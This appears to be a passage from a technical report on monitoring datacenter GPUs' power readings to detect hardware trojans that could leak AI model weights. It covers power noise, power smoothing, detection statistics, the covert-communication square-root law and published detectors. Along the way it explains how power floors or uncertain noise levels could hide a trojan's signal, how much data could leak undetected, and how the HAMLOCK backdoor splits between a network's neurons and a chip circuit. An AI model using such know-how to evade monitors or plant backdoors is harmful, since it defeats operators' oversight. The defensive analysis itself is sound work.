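Most measurements across large fleets are of speed, not power. *PRISM* (2025) reports timings of matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, on 2,944 to 6,808 GPUs. The timings varied between GPUs by 1.6% to 14%, depending on the multiplication. When one typical GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times, its timings varied by 1% to 6.5%.

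*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports an older survey of five clusters, with 400 to 27,000 GPUs each, in which speed varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. Some outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. *PAL* (2024), which draws on the same survey, reports that temperature and cooling did not explain all of the variation, and that the variation was consistent across times of day and days of the week. *GEM* (2026) found similarly persistent differences on three other kinds of accelerator, where the same chips were fastest and slowest at every batch size.

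These percentages can't be read as differences in watts. When a chip reaches its power limit, the controller lowers its clock speed until power falls back within the limit. Two chips can therefore draw the same 700 watts while the one with more leakage current runs more slowly. A trojan that drew 20 extra watts on a chip already at its limit might not raise the power reading. It would slow the chip slightly instead, so a defender would have to look for the lost speed.

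Below the power limit, GPUs do differ in how much power they draw. Wang and colleagues measured about 78 watts per GPU on one H100 server with a model loaded but no requests running, and about 126 watts on their other H100 servers. They attribute the gap to the servers, not to the chips alone, and they had locked the clock speed on the first server. Still, a monitor with a baseline of 78 watts for every idle H100 would register about 48 watts of unexplained power per GPU on the other servers, even with no trojan present.

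### Limits, clocks and cooling

Operators often set the power limit themselves. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) mentions a computing centre that limits its H200s to 600 watts instead of the usual 700. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues first limited GB200s, which can draw 1,200 watts, to 960 watts, then raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring real workloads.

Meta's limits also change while jobs run, because the system described earlier lowers the power limits of GPUs on any circuit that nears its capacity. In one test, a one-minute surge from a high-priority job cut the average power of servers running other jobs by about 7%, and their GPUs kept the lower limit for six more minutes. The effect can also spread beyond the circuit, because when one GPU slows down, all the others in its training job have to wait for it, so their power falls too. Someone checking the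 settings of one of those other GPUs would not find the cause there.

Software updates can change the relationship between a GPU's power and clock speed. *Chopper* (2025) compared two versions of a tool that splits training across GPUs. With the newer version, the GPUs ran at 20–25% higher clock speeds but used almost the same power. A monitor that estimated power from clock speed would have been wrong after the update, even though the model and its main calculations were the same.

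Uneven cooling also causes differences between GPUs in the same room. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied clusters of H100, H200 and MI250 GPUs and found that a GPU's location affected how hot it ran and how much it had to slow down. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, 2025) found that the hotter GPUs in a server slowed the cooler ones during training, because all the GPUs had to work at the same pace.

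By the earlier estimate for the L40S, the rhythm of training barely shows in temperature: swinging between idle and heavy load once a second would move it by only about 0.15 °C. Checkpoints last long enough to show. With the same 40-second time constant and 36.2 °C between idle and heavy load, a 20-second checkpoint at idle would lower the temperature by

36.2 °C × (1 − e^(−20/40)) ≈ 14 °C

Temperature logs should therefore show checkpoints, restarts and long idle periods clearly. Chip temperature also depends on cooling. If the air entering the server warms by 1 °C, the chip warms by about 1 °C too, the same rise that 8 extra watts would cause on the L40S. Without a record of the incoming air or coolant temperature, an operator can't tell whether a change in cooling or extra power caused the rise.

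Season affects readings more on meters that include cooling equipment. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling power rose in summer and at times exceeded what Meta had planned for. Weather and cooling records cover this variation, which job logs omit.

### Power smoothing

Large power swings can damage equipment on the electricity grid, so datacenter operators have started to smooth them. One method gives the GPU pointless work whenever it would otherwise be waiting. Meta's version runs dummy calculations all the time and can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200. It times its own instructions and backs off wherever they slow down, because a slowdown suggests that the real job needs the same circuits. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw and slowed the job by less than 3%.

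The GB200 can also do this in hardware. The operator sets a power floor, and the GPU burns extra power whenever its work would take it below that floor. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor at 65% of TDP on real chips and simulated one at 90%, the highest setting available. The simulated floor increased energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks of at least 110% of TDP are still possible, so even with the highest floor, GPU power can vary by at least 20% of TDP, or 240 watts on a 1,200-watt chip.

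Another approach is to store energy in the rack. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU, enough to supply 1,000 watts for 65 milliseconds. In a training test, these power supplies reduced peak demand from the grid by 30%. EasyRider uses a battery for longer dips, which need more energy.

Smoothing the power trace with dummy work may not make a small signal easier to find. The training swing was at least partly predictable, while the dummy load depends on what the real job is doing from moment to moment. Unless the operator logs how much power the smoother draws, smoothing replaces a large variation whose cause is known with a smaller one that is harder to explain.

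A power floor could also hide a trojan directly. Suppose the floor is 1,080 watts and the real work needs 700 watts during a communication phase, so the GPU burns another 380 watts to reach the floor. If a trojan draws 20 watts and the controller regulates total power, the GPU burns only 360 extra watts and the reading stays at 1,080. Choukse and colleagues say the feature uses hardware counters as well as the power controller. If it relies on activity counters that miss the trojan's circuits, the trojan's 20 watts could still appear in the reading. Nobody seems to have tested this.

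Energy storage, by contrast, doesn't change what the GPU draws. NVIDIA says that the fluctuations remain inside the rack, so the GPU's own sensor still measures them, while meters upstream of the storage measure a filtered version. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), by the group behind EasyRider, gives an example in which the power of a 40-megawatt cluster may change by at most 2 megawatts a second. In EasyRider's control equation, that corresponds to a time constant of 40 ÷ 2 = 20 seconds. The formula for how the L40S's slow warming weakens ripples also applies to this filter, so about 0.8% of a 1-hertz ripple gets through, and a 5-watt ripple at that frequency would reach the upstream meter as 0.04 watts. A constant extra 5 watts would get through in full.

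Smoothing therefore probably hurts a monitor more often than it helps. Energy storage does the least harm, if the monitor measures power at the GPUs. Dummy work and power floors distort even those measurements, although logging the artificial load would help correct some of the distortion.

### What the logs can explain

A monitor only has to explain a change in power after it happens, not predict it. The power trace in *Active Filter Design* includes a fault that made the cluster's power fall at up to 193.7 megawatts a second. Nobody could have scheduled that drop, but a job log would normally record that the job failed at that moment. Iterations, checkpoints, restarts and changes to power limits can all leave similar records.

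Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates GPU power during inference from the model's size, the number and length of active requests, and the hardware settings. *From Servers to Sites* had also found that measured power closely followed the number of active requests. When Wang and colleagues replayed 27 stretches of bursty traffic and estimated power using the log of each request, the median second-by-second error was 2.8%. At 600 watts that is about 17 watts, close to the 20-watt pulse in the earlier example, and half of the errors were larger.

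The sensor readings in that test were smoothed over about a second, so the errors at shorter timescales could be larger. The formula also works best on the kinds of model used to fit it. For a Llama model from outside that group, it overestimated average power by 10.4% under steady load. An operator could correct a constant error like this, but would have to measure each new model first.

Activity counters on the chip can provide information that job logs lack. Jain and colleagues used them to estimate how much the GPU's circuits were switching, which largely determines how much power it draws. The typical error was about 6% for two inference workloads and 12% for training. They designed the estimate to prevent excessive power peaks, so one designed for monitoring might be more accurate.

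A cloud provider may know less about what its GPUs are running than a company that trains its own models. Choukse and colleagues say that most large cloud providers give customers direct access to the GPUs, which makes power-smoothing software hard to install without the customer's help. The provider may also lack the customer's job logs, so it might not be able to tell a rise in power caused by a new batch size from an unexplained one.

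Differences between chips don't appear in job logs, but they are stable enough for a monitor to learn from each chip's history. That history also includes the power drawn by any trojan that has been on since the chip was installed. If the trojan draws 5 extra watts, the monitor will treat those watts as normal.

The remaining noise is partly fast and partly slow. The fast part comes from the mismatch between short kernels and the power controller. Jain and colleagues found that the same calculation can draw different amounts of power depending on which kernel ran before it, and controllers on different GPUs adjust at different times. Ordinary job logs don't record enough detail to explain these variations, but they last only milliseconds and should largely cancel out over a long average.

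Slow changes are a more serious problem for a search that lasts hours. When a GPU's cooler clogs or its network link degrades, its readings can drift for a long time before anyone records a fault, and averaging won't remove the drift. Temperature, clock speed and error counts may explain some of it. The rest is noise that looks much like the small, lasting change in power that a trojan leaking a large model might cause.

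## How small a power signal could a monitor find?

The fast noise in a GPU's power readings largely cancels over a long average, so a monitor can find a signal much smaller than the noise if it has enough readings. The number of readings it needs depends mostly on what the defender knows about the signal.

After the monitor subtracts the power that the known work should draw, the remainder contains noise and possibly a hidden signal. The noise includes sensor error and any error in the workload estimate. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem in radio, where a listener subtracts a public transmission and searches the remainder for a secret one. The limit on what the listener can find depends on the total noise variance, which is the variance of the receiver's noise plus the variance of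 the subtraction error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if a GPU's power sensor has 2 watts of noise and the workload estimate has an error of 10 watts, the total is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2 watts, which a perfect sensor would reduce only to 10.

Suppose a 1-watt signal is hidden in a residual with 10 watts of noise, and the monitor gets 10 readings a second, each with independent noise. Assuming only 10 watts of noise is fairly generous to the monitor, because the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to inference power had a median error of about 17 watts at 600 watts.

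### If the defender knows the pattern

Suppose the signal adds 1 watt at some moments and removes 1 watt at others, and the defender knows which are which. The monitor reverses the sign of the residual at the low moments, so the signal always counts as plus 1 watt, and then averages all the readings. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it gradually cancels. If the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, the average of N readings has standard deviation σ/√N.

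On a clean chip the average should be close to zero, and on an infected chip it should be close to A, the size of the signal. The distance between the two, in standard deviations, is

separation = A ÷ (σ/√N) = A√N/σ

For a separation of 5, √N has to be 50. That takes 2,500 readings, or about 4 minutes.

If the clean and infected averages are 5 standard deviations apart, an alarm set halfway between them would go off in about 0.6% of clean tests and miss about 0.6% of infected ones. Raising the threshold to the infected average would reduce false alarms to one in 3.5 million clean tests, but the alarm would miss half of the infected ones.

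### If the defender doesn't know the pattern

Without the pattern, the monitor can't tell which signs to reverse, and a plain average of the residual stays near zero even when there is a signal. But the signal makes the residual slightly more variable. To measure this, the monitor can square each reading, so that highs and lows don't cancel out, and average the squares. The result should be close to σ² (100 in the example) on a clean chip and σ² + A² (101) on an infected one.

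Engineers call this an energy detector or a radiometer. Radio astronomers use the same method to find faint sources. In the simplest version, described in lecture notes hosted by UC Davis, a filter selects a range of frequencies, a detector squares the voltage, an integrator averages the result, and a meter records it.

The average of the squares also fluctuates. He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, give its variance as 2σ⁴/N when the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and N is large. The standard deviation is therefore σ²√(2/N), and

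separation = A² ÷ (σ²√(2/N)) = (A²/σ²)√(N/2)

In the example, A²/σ² is 0.01, so √(N/2) has to be 500 for a separation of 5. That requires 500,000 readings, which take about 14 hours to collect.

Halving the signal multiplies the time needed to detect it by 4 if the defender knows the pattern and by 16 if not. The table gives the time to reach a separation of 5 with 10 watts of noise and 10 independent readings a second.

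| Signal | Known pattern | Unknown pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 W | 10 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 2 W | 1 minute | 52 minutes |
| 1 W | 4 minutes | 14 hours |
| 0.5 W | 17 minutes | 9 days |

A defender looking for an unfamiliar trojan usually does not know the pattern in its power signal, but the trojan's owner does. This was true of the 2009 trojans that leaked encryption keys in signals below the noise level.

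Partial knowledge helps a lot. If the defender suspects a regular ripple but doesn't know its frequency, the monitor can test every frequency the readings can distinguish, about 1,250 for 2,500 readings. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so the alarm threshold must rise from 5 standard deviations to between 6 and 7. Finding a 1-watt ripple would then take 7 or 8 minutes, much closer to 4 minutes than to 14 hours.

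### Why more data can stop helping

The energy detector has to distinguish a variance of 101 from one of 100, so it only works if the defender knows the clean variance to much better than 1%. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10.05 watts instead of 10, a clean chip would also have a variance of 101 and give the same result as an infected one. More readings would measure the variance more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the extra variance came from noise or a trojan.

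Radio engineers encountered this limit when designing equipment to find unused frequencies by listening for faint transmissions. Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai named it the "SNR wall", after the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (2016) defines the wall as the SNR below which a detector can't guarantee that its false alarm and missed detection rates are both at most 50%, however many samples it has.

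The size of the uncertainty determines where the wall is. He and colleagues consider a listener who knows only that the noise variance lies somewhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ², where ρ is slightly more than 1. In the worst case, the energy detector fails for any signal with

A² < (ρ − 1/ρ)σ²

With 10 watts of noise, the wall is at about 1.4 watts if the noise variance is uncertain by 1% either way (ρ = 1.01), and about 4.4 watts if it is uncertain by 10%. The table's figure of 9 days for a half-watt signal therefore holds only if the defender knows the noise variance to within a small fraction of 1%.

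In simulations of radio receivers, uncertainty about the noise level made detection much less reliable. In *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008), an energy detector given the noise variance found more signals as it took more samples. When the variance was uncertain, more samples hardly changed the detection rate, and the false alarm rate was far above the 10% target. *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010) kept false alarms at 5% by setting the threshold for the highest noise level the receiver might have. With that threshold, an uncertainty of 8% cut the detection rate to about 28%, compared with more than 99.9% when the noise level was known but the receiver had other common hardware faults.

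The wall describes the worst case. He and colleagues argue that this exaggerates how hard a signal is to detect, because the noise is usually not at its worst value, so they average over the range of possible noise levels. In the 1-watt example, with 1% uncertainty either way, their formula gives a false alarm rate and a missed detection rate that add up to about 50% even with unlimited data, compared with 100% for random guessing. The best threshold catches every infected chip but also flags about half of the clean ones, which is too many for an operator to realistically send to a laboratory.

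One remedy is to measure the noise when there is no signal. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a listener can use quiet periods to learn the noise level accurately, so a sender gains no lasting advantage from noise that is unknown but steady. Noise that keeps changing does help the sender, because measurements from a quiet period no longer apply.

This remedy needs a lot of clean data. If the defender estimates the clean variance from 500,000 readings and then tests another 500,000, both averages fluctuate, and the separation falls from 5 to about 3.5. Restoring it to 5 takes a million readings of each kind, or about 28 hours of clean operation followed by 28 hours of testing, and the noise level must stay steady throughout. If the trojan is always on, there are no clean hours to measure, and the defender would need a golden reference.

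Another remedy is a detector that doesn't need the noise level. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* mainly proposes looking for correlations between samples instead of extra power, and in the simulations this did much better than an energy detector with an uncertain noise level. But *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* shows that one such detector has a wall of its own. The detector depends on the noise being white, meaning that the noise in one sample is unrelated to the noise in the next, and any uncertainty about that creates the wall. GPU power residuals are unlikely to be white, because a wrong estimate of the workload usually stays wrong for many readings in a row.

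A detector that knows the pattern is much less sensitive to errors in the estimated noise level. A 1% error in the variance changes the standard deviation by only 0.5%, so a separation of 5 might really be 4.98. Its weakness is normal work that happens to follow the same pattern. The worst example is a constant increase in power. The defender knows exactly what the signal looks like, a constant extra 1 watt, but an estimate of normal power that is 1 watt too low produces an identical residual. At 600 watts, that is an error of less than 0.2%, and averaging does not remove it.

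### Correlated noise, averaging and changing workloads

Both formulas assume independent readings, but real readings are often correlated. Suppose the noise in each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the next, and the correlation fades steadily over later readings. Averaging then removes noise more slowly, so finding a constant 1-watt increase would take 19 times as many readings, or about 80 minutes instead of 4. The energy detector would need between 9 and 10 times as many, or five and a half days instead of 14 hours.

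If the defender knows how the noise is correlated, the monitor can predict part of each reading from the previous one and subtract it. In this example, that would cut the noise from 10 watts to about 4.4. This would help detect a signal that changes quickly, but not a constant one, because the subtraction would also remove nine-tenths of the constant signal.

The sensor's own averaging also makes readings correlated. If software polls the H100's default reading ten times a second, it gets ten overlapping one-second averages, which together contain about as much information as a single reading. This doesn't make a constant signal harder to detect, because each one-second average has less noise. Averaging ten values with 10 watts of independent noise each reduces the noise to about 3.2 watts, and 250 such averages give the same separation of 5 in the same 4 minutes.

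Averaging shrinks a fast signal along with the noise. Only about 3% of a 10.5-hertz ripple remains in a one-second average, so a 1-watt signal at that frequency becomes about 0.03 watts, in 3.2 watts of noise. A defender who knew the pattern would need about three days to find it, while one using an energy detector would need almost two centuries. For fast signals of unknown shape, the sensor's update rate and averaging window can matter more than how long the operator keeps the records.

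Residual noise varies with the GPU's workload. It might be 10 watts while the GPU serves bursty requests and 2 watts while it is idle. At 2 watts, an energy detector could find the 1-watt signal in 80 seconds, so a short quiet period can be more useful for detection than a busy day. An operator could create such periods by running a simple, repeatable test job, but this works only if the trojan is active during the test, and one with a trigger might not be.

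On busy GPUs, each new job, batch size or software version can also change the clean variance, and the monitor must estimate the new value before it can use the readings. The detector in the example needs 14 hours at a constant noise level, and many inference workloads probably don't stay constant for that long. A monitor could combine data from several shorter periods of the same kind of work, but only if its records identify those periods correctly.

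### False alarms across a fleet

The cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe has about 83,000 GPUs. If a monitor tested each one every hour for a year, it would run

83,000 × 24 × 365 ≈ 730 million tests

With the alarm set at 3 standard deviations, about 980,000 of those tests would give a false alarm even if every chip were clean. At 5 standard deviations, the number falls to about 210. To expect only one false alarm a year, the operator needs a threshold just under 6 standard deviations.

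A signal has to be only somewhat stronger than a high threshold to be detected reliably. With the threshold at 6, a signal with a separation of 6 sets off an alarm only half of the time, but one with a separation of 8 does so about 98% of the time. In the example, an hour of readings contains 36,000 samples, which is enough to reach a separation of 8 if the signal is at least 0.42 watts and its pattern is known, or at least 2.4 watts if the pattern is unknown. It would be very useful for a defender to be able to search tens of thousands of GPUs for a signal of a few watts with one false alarm a year.

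The calculation assumes that the noise on different GPUs is independent and has the expected variance. A signal of 2.4 watts raises the variance by only 6%, so a new kind of job that raised it by the same amount would set off the alarm on almost every GPU running it. The operator would then get thousands of false alarms in an hour instead of one in a year. Looking at them together, the operator could easily recognise them as false, because a trojan is unlikely to appear on all those GPUs just as a new job starts.

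Rare events cause a similar problem on single GPUs. A threshold near 6 standard deviations gives the intended false alarm rate only if the bell curve describes the clean results correctly down to probabilities of one in 730 million. Faults and restarts can produce large residuals far more often than that. The operator can't easily check the fit that far out, because the whole fleet produces only 730 million hourly results in a year.

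### Tests that run continuously

Hourly tests use the data inefficiently. A signal that starts in the middle of an hour is present in only half of that hour's readings, and each test ignores all earlier hours. If an operator instead recalculated the result after every reading and stopped at the first alarm, the false alarm rate would be much higher than for a single test, because the noise would have many more chances to cross a fixed threshold.

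Statisticians designed sequential tests for this purpose. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces them to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The first rule, by Walter Shewhart, raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It was simple but slow to find small changes, because it used only the latest measurement.

The later CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running score. For each new reading, it calculates how much more likely the reading would be with a signal than without one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score:

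new score = max(0, old score + log(likelihood with signal ÷ likelihood without signal))

On a clean chip the score tends to fall, but it cannot go below zero, so a later signal takes less time to raise it to the alarm level. After a signal starts, the score tends to rise, and the test raises an alarm when it passes a threshold b. On clean data, the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least e^b.

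The logarithm makes strict thresholds cheap. Halme and Koivunen give the average delay before a good test finds a change as approximately

delay = log(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the relative entropy, which measures how much the readings differ with and without the signal. For a known pattern it is A²/2σ², which is 0.005 in the example. For an unknown pattern, Ahmadi and colleagues' formula gives about A⁴/4σ⁴, or 0.000025.

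To expect one false alarm a year from all 83,000 GPUs, at ten readings a second, each GPU's test has to run for an average of about 26 trillion readings between false alarms. The natural logarithm of 26 trillion is about 31, so the delay is

- known pattern: 31 ÷ 0.005 = 6,200 readings, or about 10 minutes;
- unknown pattern: 31 ÷ 0.000025 = 1.24 million readings, or about 34 hours.

If the operator accepted one false alarm per GPU per year, or 83,000 a year in total, the two delays would fall only to about 6.5 minutes and 22 hours. Detection takes a little over one and a half times as long when the 83,000 false alarms are reduced to one.

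CUSUM needs a model of the readings with the signal and another without it, and a defender lacks at least the model with the signal. A common solution is to run several tests in parallel, each for a different signal size. For the clean readings, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a test that needs only a set of distributions that includes the true one. With a threshold of T, the chance of a false alarm within m readings is at most m/T for every distribution in the set. For a 1% chance of a false alarm on one GPU in a year, the threshold would be about 32 billion. The clean noise no longer has to follow an exact bell curve, but uncertainty about its variance still limits how small a signal the test can find. If the set includes clean noise with variances of both 100 and 101, the test can't count a rise from 100 to 101 as evidence of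 a signal.

Monitoring many GPUs at once also makes an alarm harder to interpret. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any test with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise one. If no chip is infected and the operator waits for the first alarm, every report at that point is false. They therefore measure errors relative to the expected length of monitoring. An operator who expects to monitor for at most a year and can accept a 5% share of false reports on average would choose a test whose error grows by at most 5 percentage points a year.

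The method can also combine evidence from several GPUs. If many chips look suspicious, it needs less evidence to report each one. This would help find a trojan that someone added to a whole batch of chips. Deciding whether anything is wrong in the fleet takes even less evidence. If 100 GPUs carried the 1-watt signal and a monitor pooled their squared residuals, it would collect the necessary 500,000 readings in about 8 minutes instead of 14 hours. However, pooling would not average out any error in the assumed noise level that the GPUs share.

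### The square-root law

The detection formulas also limit how much data a sender can hide, a result known as the square-root law of covert communication. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that a sender who uses a noisy channel n times can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n while the listener does little better than guess whether anything was sent. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the listener becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the intended receiver can't read it reliably.

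*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) uses an energy detector to explain the intuition. Over n readings, the total energy of the noise is about nσ², and it normally fluctuates by an amount proportional to σ²√n. A signal is hard to find if its total energy stays within that fluctuation. Because the allowed total grows only as √n, the sender has to use less power per reading as n increases.

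The proof assumes that the listener and the receiver both have independent Gaussian noise of constant power, and that the sender and receiver share a secret the listener doesn't know. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the same limit holds for Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation, and extends the law to some kinds of noise in which extreme values are more common.

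Ahmadi and colleagues calculate how much data a trojan could leak before a monitor could reliably detect it. Suppose the receiver has as much noise as the monitor, and the monitor's false alarm and missed detection rates must add up to at least 90%. At ten readings a second, their formula gives a limit of about 190 bits in one day and only 380 in four. Leaking a 256-bit key would take just under two days, while leaking a one-terabyte model would take several billion billion years. Under these assumptions, a trojan could leak a key with little risk of detection by any test, but an ideal monitor would catch one that leaked a large model.

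Real monitors don't meet the law's assumptions, and this favours the sender. The law assumes that the listener observes everything the sender transmits, but a GPU's power sensor misses or smooths out fast changes. It also assumes that the listener knows when a transmission would take place. According to *Hiding Information in Noise*, a sender can hide more if the listener doesn't know this, because the listener has to search a much longer period. If the receiver has less noise than the monitor, the number of bits the sender can hide rises in proportion to the ratio of the monitor's noise variance to the receiver's.

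The most important assumption for datacenters is that the listener knows the noise variance. He et al. cite earlier work in which lasting uncertainty about the variance meant that the square-root law no longer held, and a sender could transmit undetected at a constant rate in the worst case. The amount of data then grows in proportion to time rather than its square root, so the estimate of billions of years no longer applies. In their own analysis, however, for any fixed uncertainty, the sender can keep the average chance of detection close to zero only by keeping the signal close to zero. A trojan that relied on the operator's uncertainty would therefore risk detection whenever the noise level was low or the operator's estimate was good.

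## What have detectors based on power and counters caught so far?

Detectors that use power readings or activity counters have caught hardware trojans on small test boards, software attacks on single GPUs, and AI training disguised as other work. Nobody seems to have published a test against a trojan that leaks data from a busy datacenter accelerator. The published tests still show how strong a hidden activity had to be for a detector to catch it, and how many false alarms the detectors raised.

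### Chip fingerprints

Many power-based trojan tests use a method called fingerprinting, which goes back to Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007). They adapted it from side-channel attacks on encryption, in which an attacker works out a secret key from a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. A tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same operations on each, and records their power, temperature or emissions. The tester then takes them apart to confirm that nobody has altered them. The average of their readings and the normal spread around it become the fingerprint. The tester runs the same operations on the other chips in the batch, and any chip whose readings fall too far outside the spread is a suspect.

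The dismantled chips are the golden reference. If nobody opens any chips, the fingerprint only describes what most of the batch looks like, so a trojan in every chip counts as normal. This is a serious obstacle for a GPU buyer, because an H100 has tens of billions of transistors and no published design to compare them with.

Even with a golden reference, the differences between clean chips limit what a tester can find. Averaging many readings removes the noise from one chip's measurement, but it doesn't make two clean chips alike. If the true power of clean chips has a standard deviation of s, and each of N readings adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, a trojan that draws A extra watts has

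separation = A ÷ √(s² + σ²/N)

As N grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and the separation approaches A/s. Suppose clean GPUs doing the same work draw 500 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 watts between chips. A trojan that draws 5 extra watts raises its chip's average power by half a standard deviation. An alarm set to flag one clean chip in a thousand would catch about one infected chip in 200, even in a very long test.

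Testers can lower this floor by comparing different regions of the same chip, which share much of their manufacturing variation. This requires measuring each region separately, but a GPU's power sensor measures the whole board.

Variation between chips matters less to the attacker, who can look for changes over time in a single chip. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) describes a chip with four encryption circuits, made in a commercial 65-nanometre process to test trojans that leak through a side channel. It compared the leaked signal with manufacturing variation and found that the variation did not stop the trojan from working.

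### How small a malicious circuit can be

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the size of a trojan in an AI accelerator. The attack splits a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that runs it. The attacker alters up to three of the network's neurons so that they produce very high values when a picture contains a certain pattern. A small circuit on the chip detects those values and changes the network's answer. This trojan corrupts results rather than leaking data, but its size shows how little hardware a trigger needs.

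The larger version of the circuit draws 0.0237 milliwatts. The group added it to designs for three accelerators, each built for one image classifier. It raised power by 0.01% on the accelerator for ResNet-18, which draws 186.7 milliwatts, and by 0.05% on the one for LeNet, which draws 51.6 milliwatts. It raised power by 3.39% on the accelerator for VGG-16, which draws only 0.7 milliwatts because the group had shrunk its design aggressively. The circuit never took up more than 0.1% of the chip's area.

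Amgain and colleagues conclude that normal manufacturing variation would hide the trojan. They did not run any hardware detection tests, and their figures are estimates from chip-design software. The conclusion is convincing for the two larger accelerators, where the added power is a tiny fraction of any plausible spread between chips. It is less certain for VGG-16, because a careful tester might detect a 3.39% rise.

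The study excludes GPUs, but the circuit's power would be even harder to detect on one. Its 0.0237 milliwatts is about one part in 30 million of an H100's 700 watts, and no sensor described so far could measure it. A trojan that leaks data would have to do more than this circuit, because it must also change something that a receiver can measure. The *HAMLOCK* figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the power needed to wait for a trigger, but not to the power needed to send data.

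In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the group, suggested inspecting the finished silicon for malicious circuits and monitoring the running system, for example by tracking the model's internal behaviour. That kind of monitoring could expose a trojan that changes the model's answers, but it would probably miss one that only copies weights.

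### Trojans on test boards

Detectors have had some success with trojans that people actually built. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) used a public collection of power traces that an oscilloscope recorded from two FPGA boards. The boards ran an encryption circuit or a serial port, either clean or with one of six trojans. The trojans added between 0.29% and 4.46% to the circuit's area, and some leaked the encryption key.

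The detector is a neural network trained on clean traces to predict the next power sample from the previous 50. An infected circuit should make its predictions worse, so a high average error triggers an alarm. To find the smallest change it could detect, the group added random noise to clean traces, at levels from 1% to 5% of peak power. The detector worked reliably at 3% and above, and less reliably below that.

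On a 700-watt GPU, 3% would be 21 watts, close to the 20-watt pulse in the earlier examples. The percentage may not apply to a GPU, because random noise is only a stand-in for a trojan and a GPU runs far more varied work than an encryption circuit. The detector also had several advantages that a datacenter monitor lacks. It had oscilloscope traces of a circuit doing one job over and over, and it used labelled traces from infected circuits to set its alarm threshold. It also had a nearly perfect golden reference, because an FPGA can run the clean design and then the infected one.

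A trojan can also stay dormant during the test. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed one that advanced fingerprinting could not find while it was dormant, and they argue that chips therefore also need checking during use. Forte, Bao and Srivastava propose using the temperature sensors already in many chips to detect the extra heat when a trojan activates, but they tested this only in simulation. On a GPU, temperature readings in whole degrees would usually be too coarse to reveal a trojan that draws a few watts.

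### Activity counters on a running GPU

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) applied the golden-reference idea to programs on a GPU. A recording of a whole program makes a poor reference because the GPU schedules thousands of threads slightly differently each time, so the traces drift out of alignment. *ShadowScope* therefore splits the program into its kernels and checks each one separately. To mark where each kernel starts and ends, it runs a tiny marker program before and after it, which produces a spike in the counters.

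The monitor reads counters for events such as executed instructions and memory accesses, then compares each piece of the readings with a trusted recording of the same kernel. A piece matches if its correlation with the recording is above 0.8. Four mismatches in a row set off the alarm.

The group tested this against four software attacks. A buffer overflow overwrites part of a program's memory so that the GPU runs the attacker's code. The "mind control" attack makes the GPU skip layers of a neural network. Rowhammer reads certain memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The slowdown attack blocks parts of memory that other programs need. For each program, the group recorded 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces during an attack.

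| Attack | GPU | Attacks caught, on average | False alarms, on average | Highest false alarm rate for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | V100 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Mind control | V100 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

Almusaddar and colleagues attribute the worst results to how slowly the counters can be read. Some kernels in the program with 25% false alarms finished so quickly that the monitor got fewer than 20 readings from each. In the Rowhammer test, accuracy fell when the monitor got fewer than 50 readings from a kernel. NVIDIA's software also restricts which counters a monitor can read together, and reading them slows down the program being monitored.

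Other work on the same GPU makes the comparison harder. When one neural network ran alone, its traces had an average similarity of 0.982, where 1 is identical. The average fell to 0.953 when extra copies of the same network ran alongside it, and to 0.897 when a simple program that adds lists of numbers ran alongside it instead. The group warns that similarity this low could cause more false alarms.

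Even at the 4% average, one such check on each of the 83,000 GPUs in Meta's cluster would wrongly flag about 3,300 of them.

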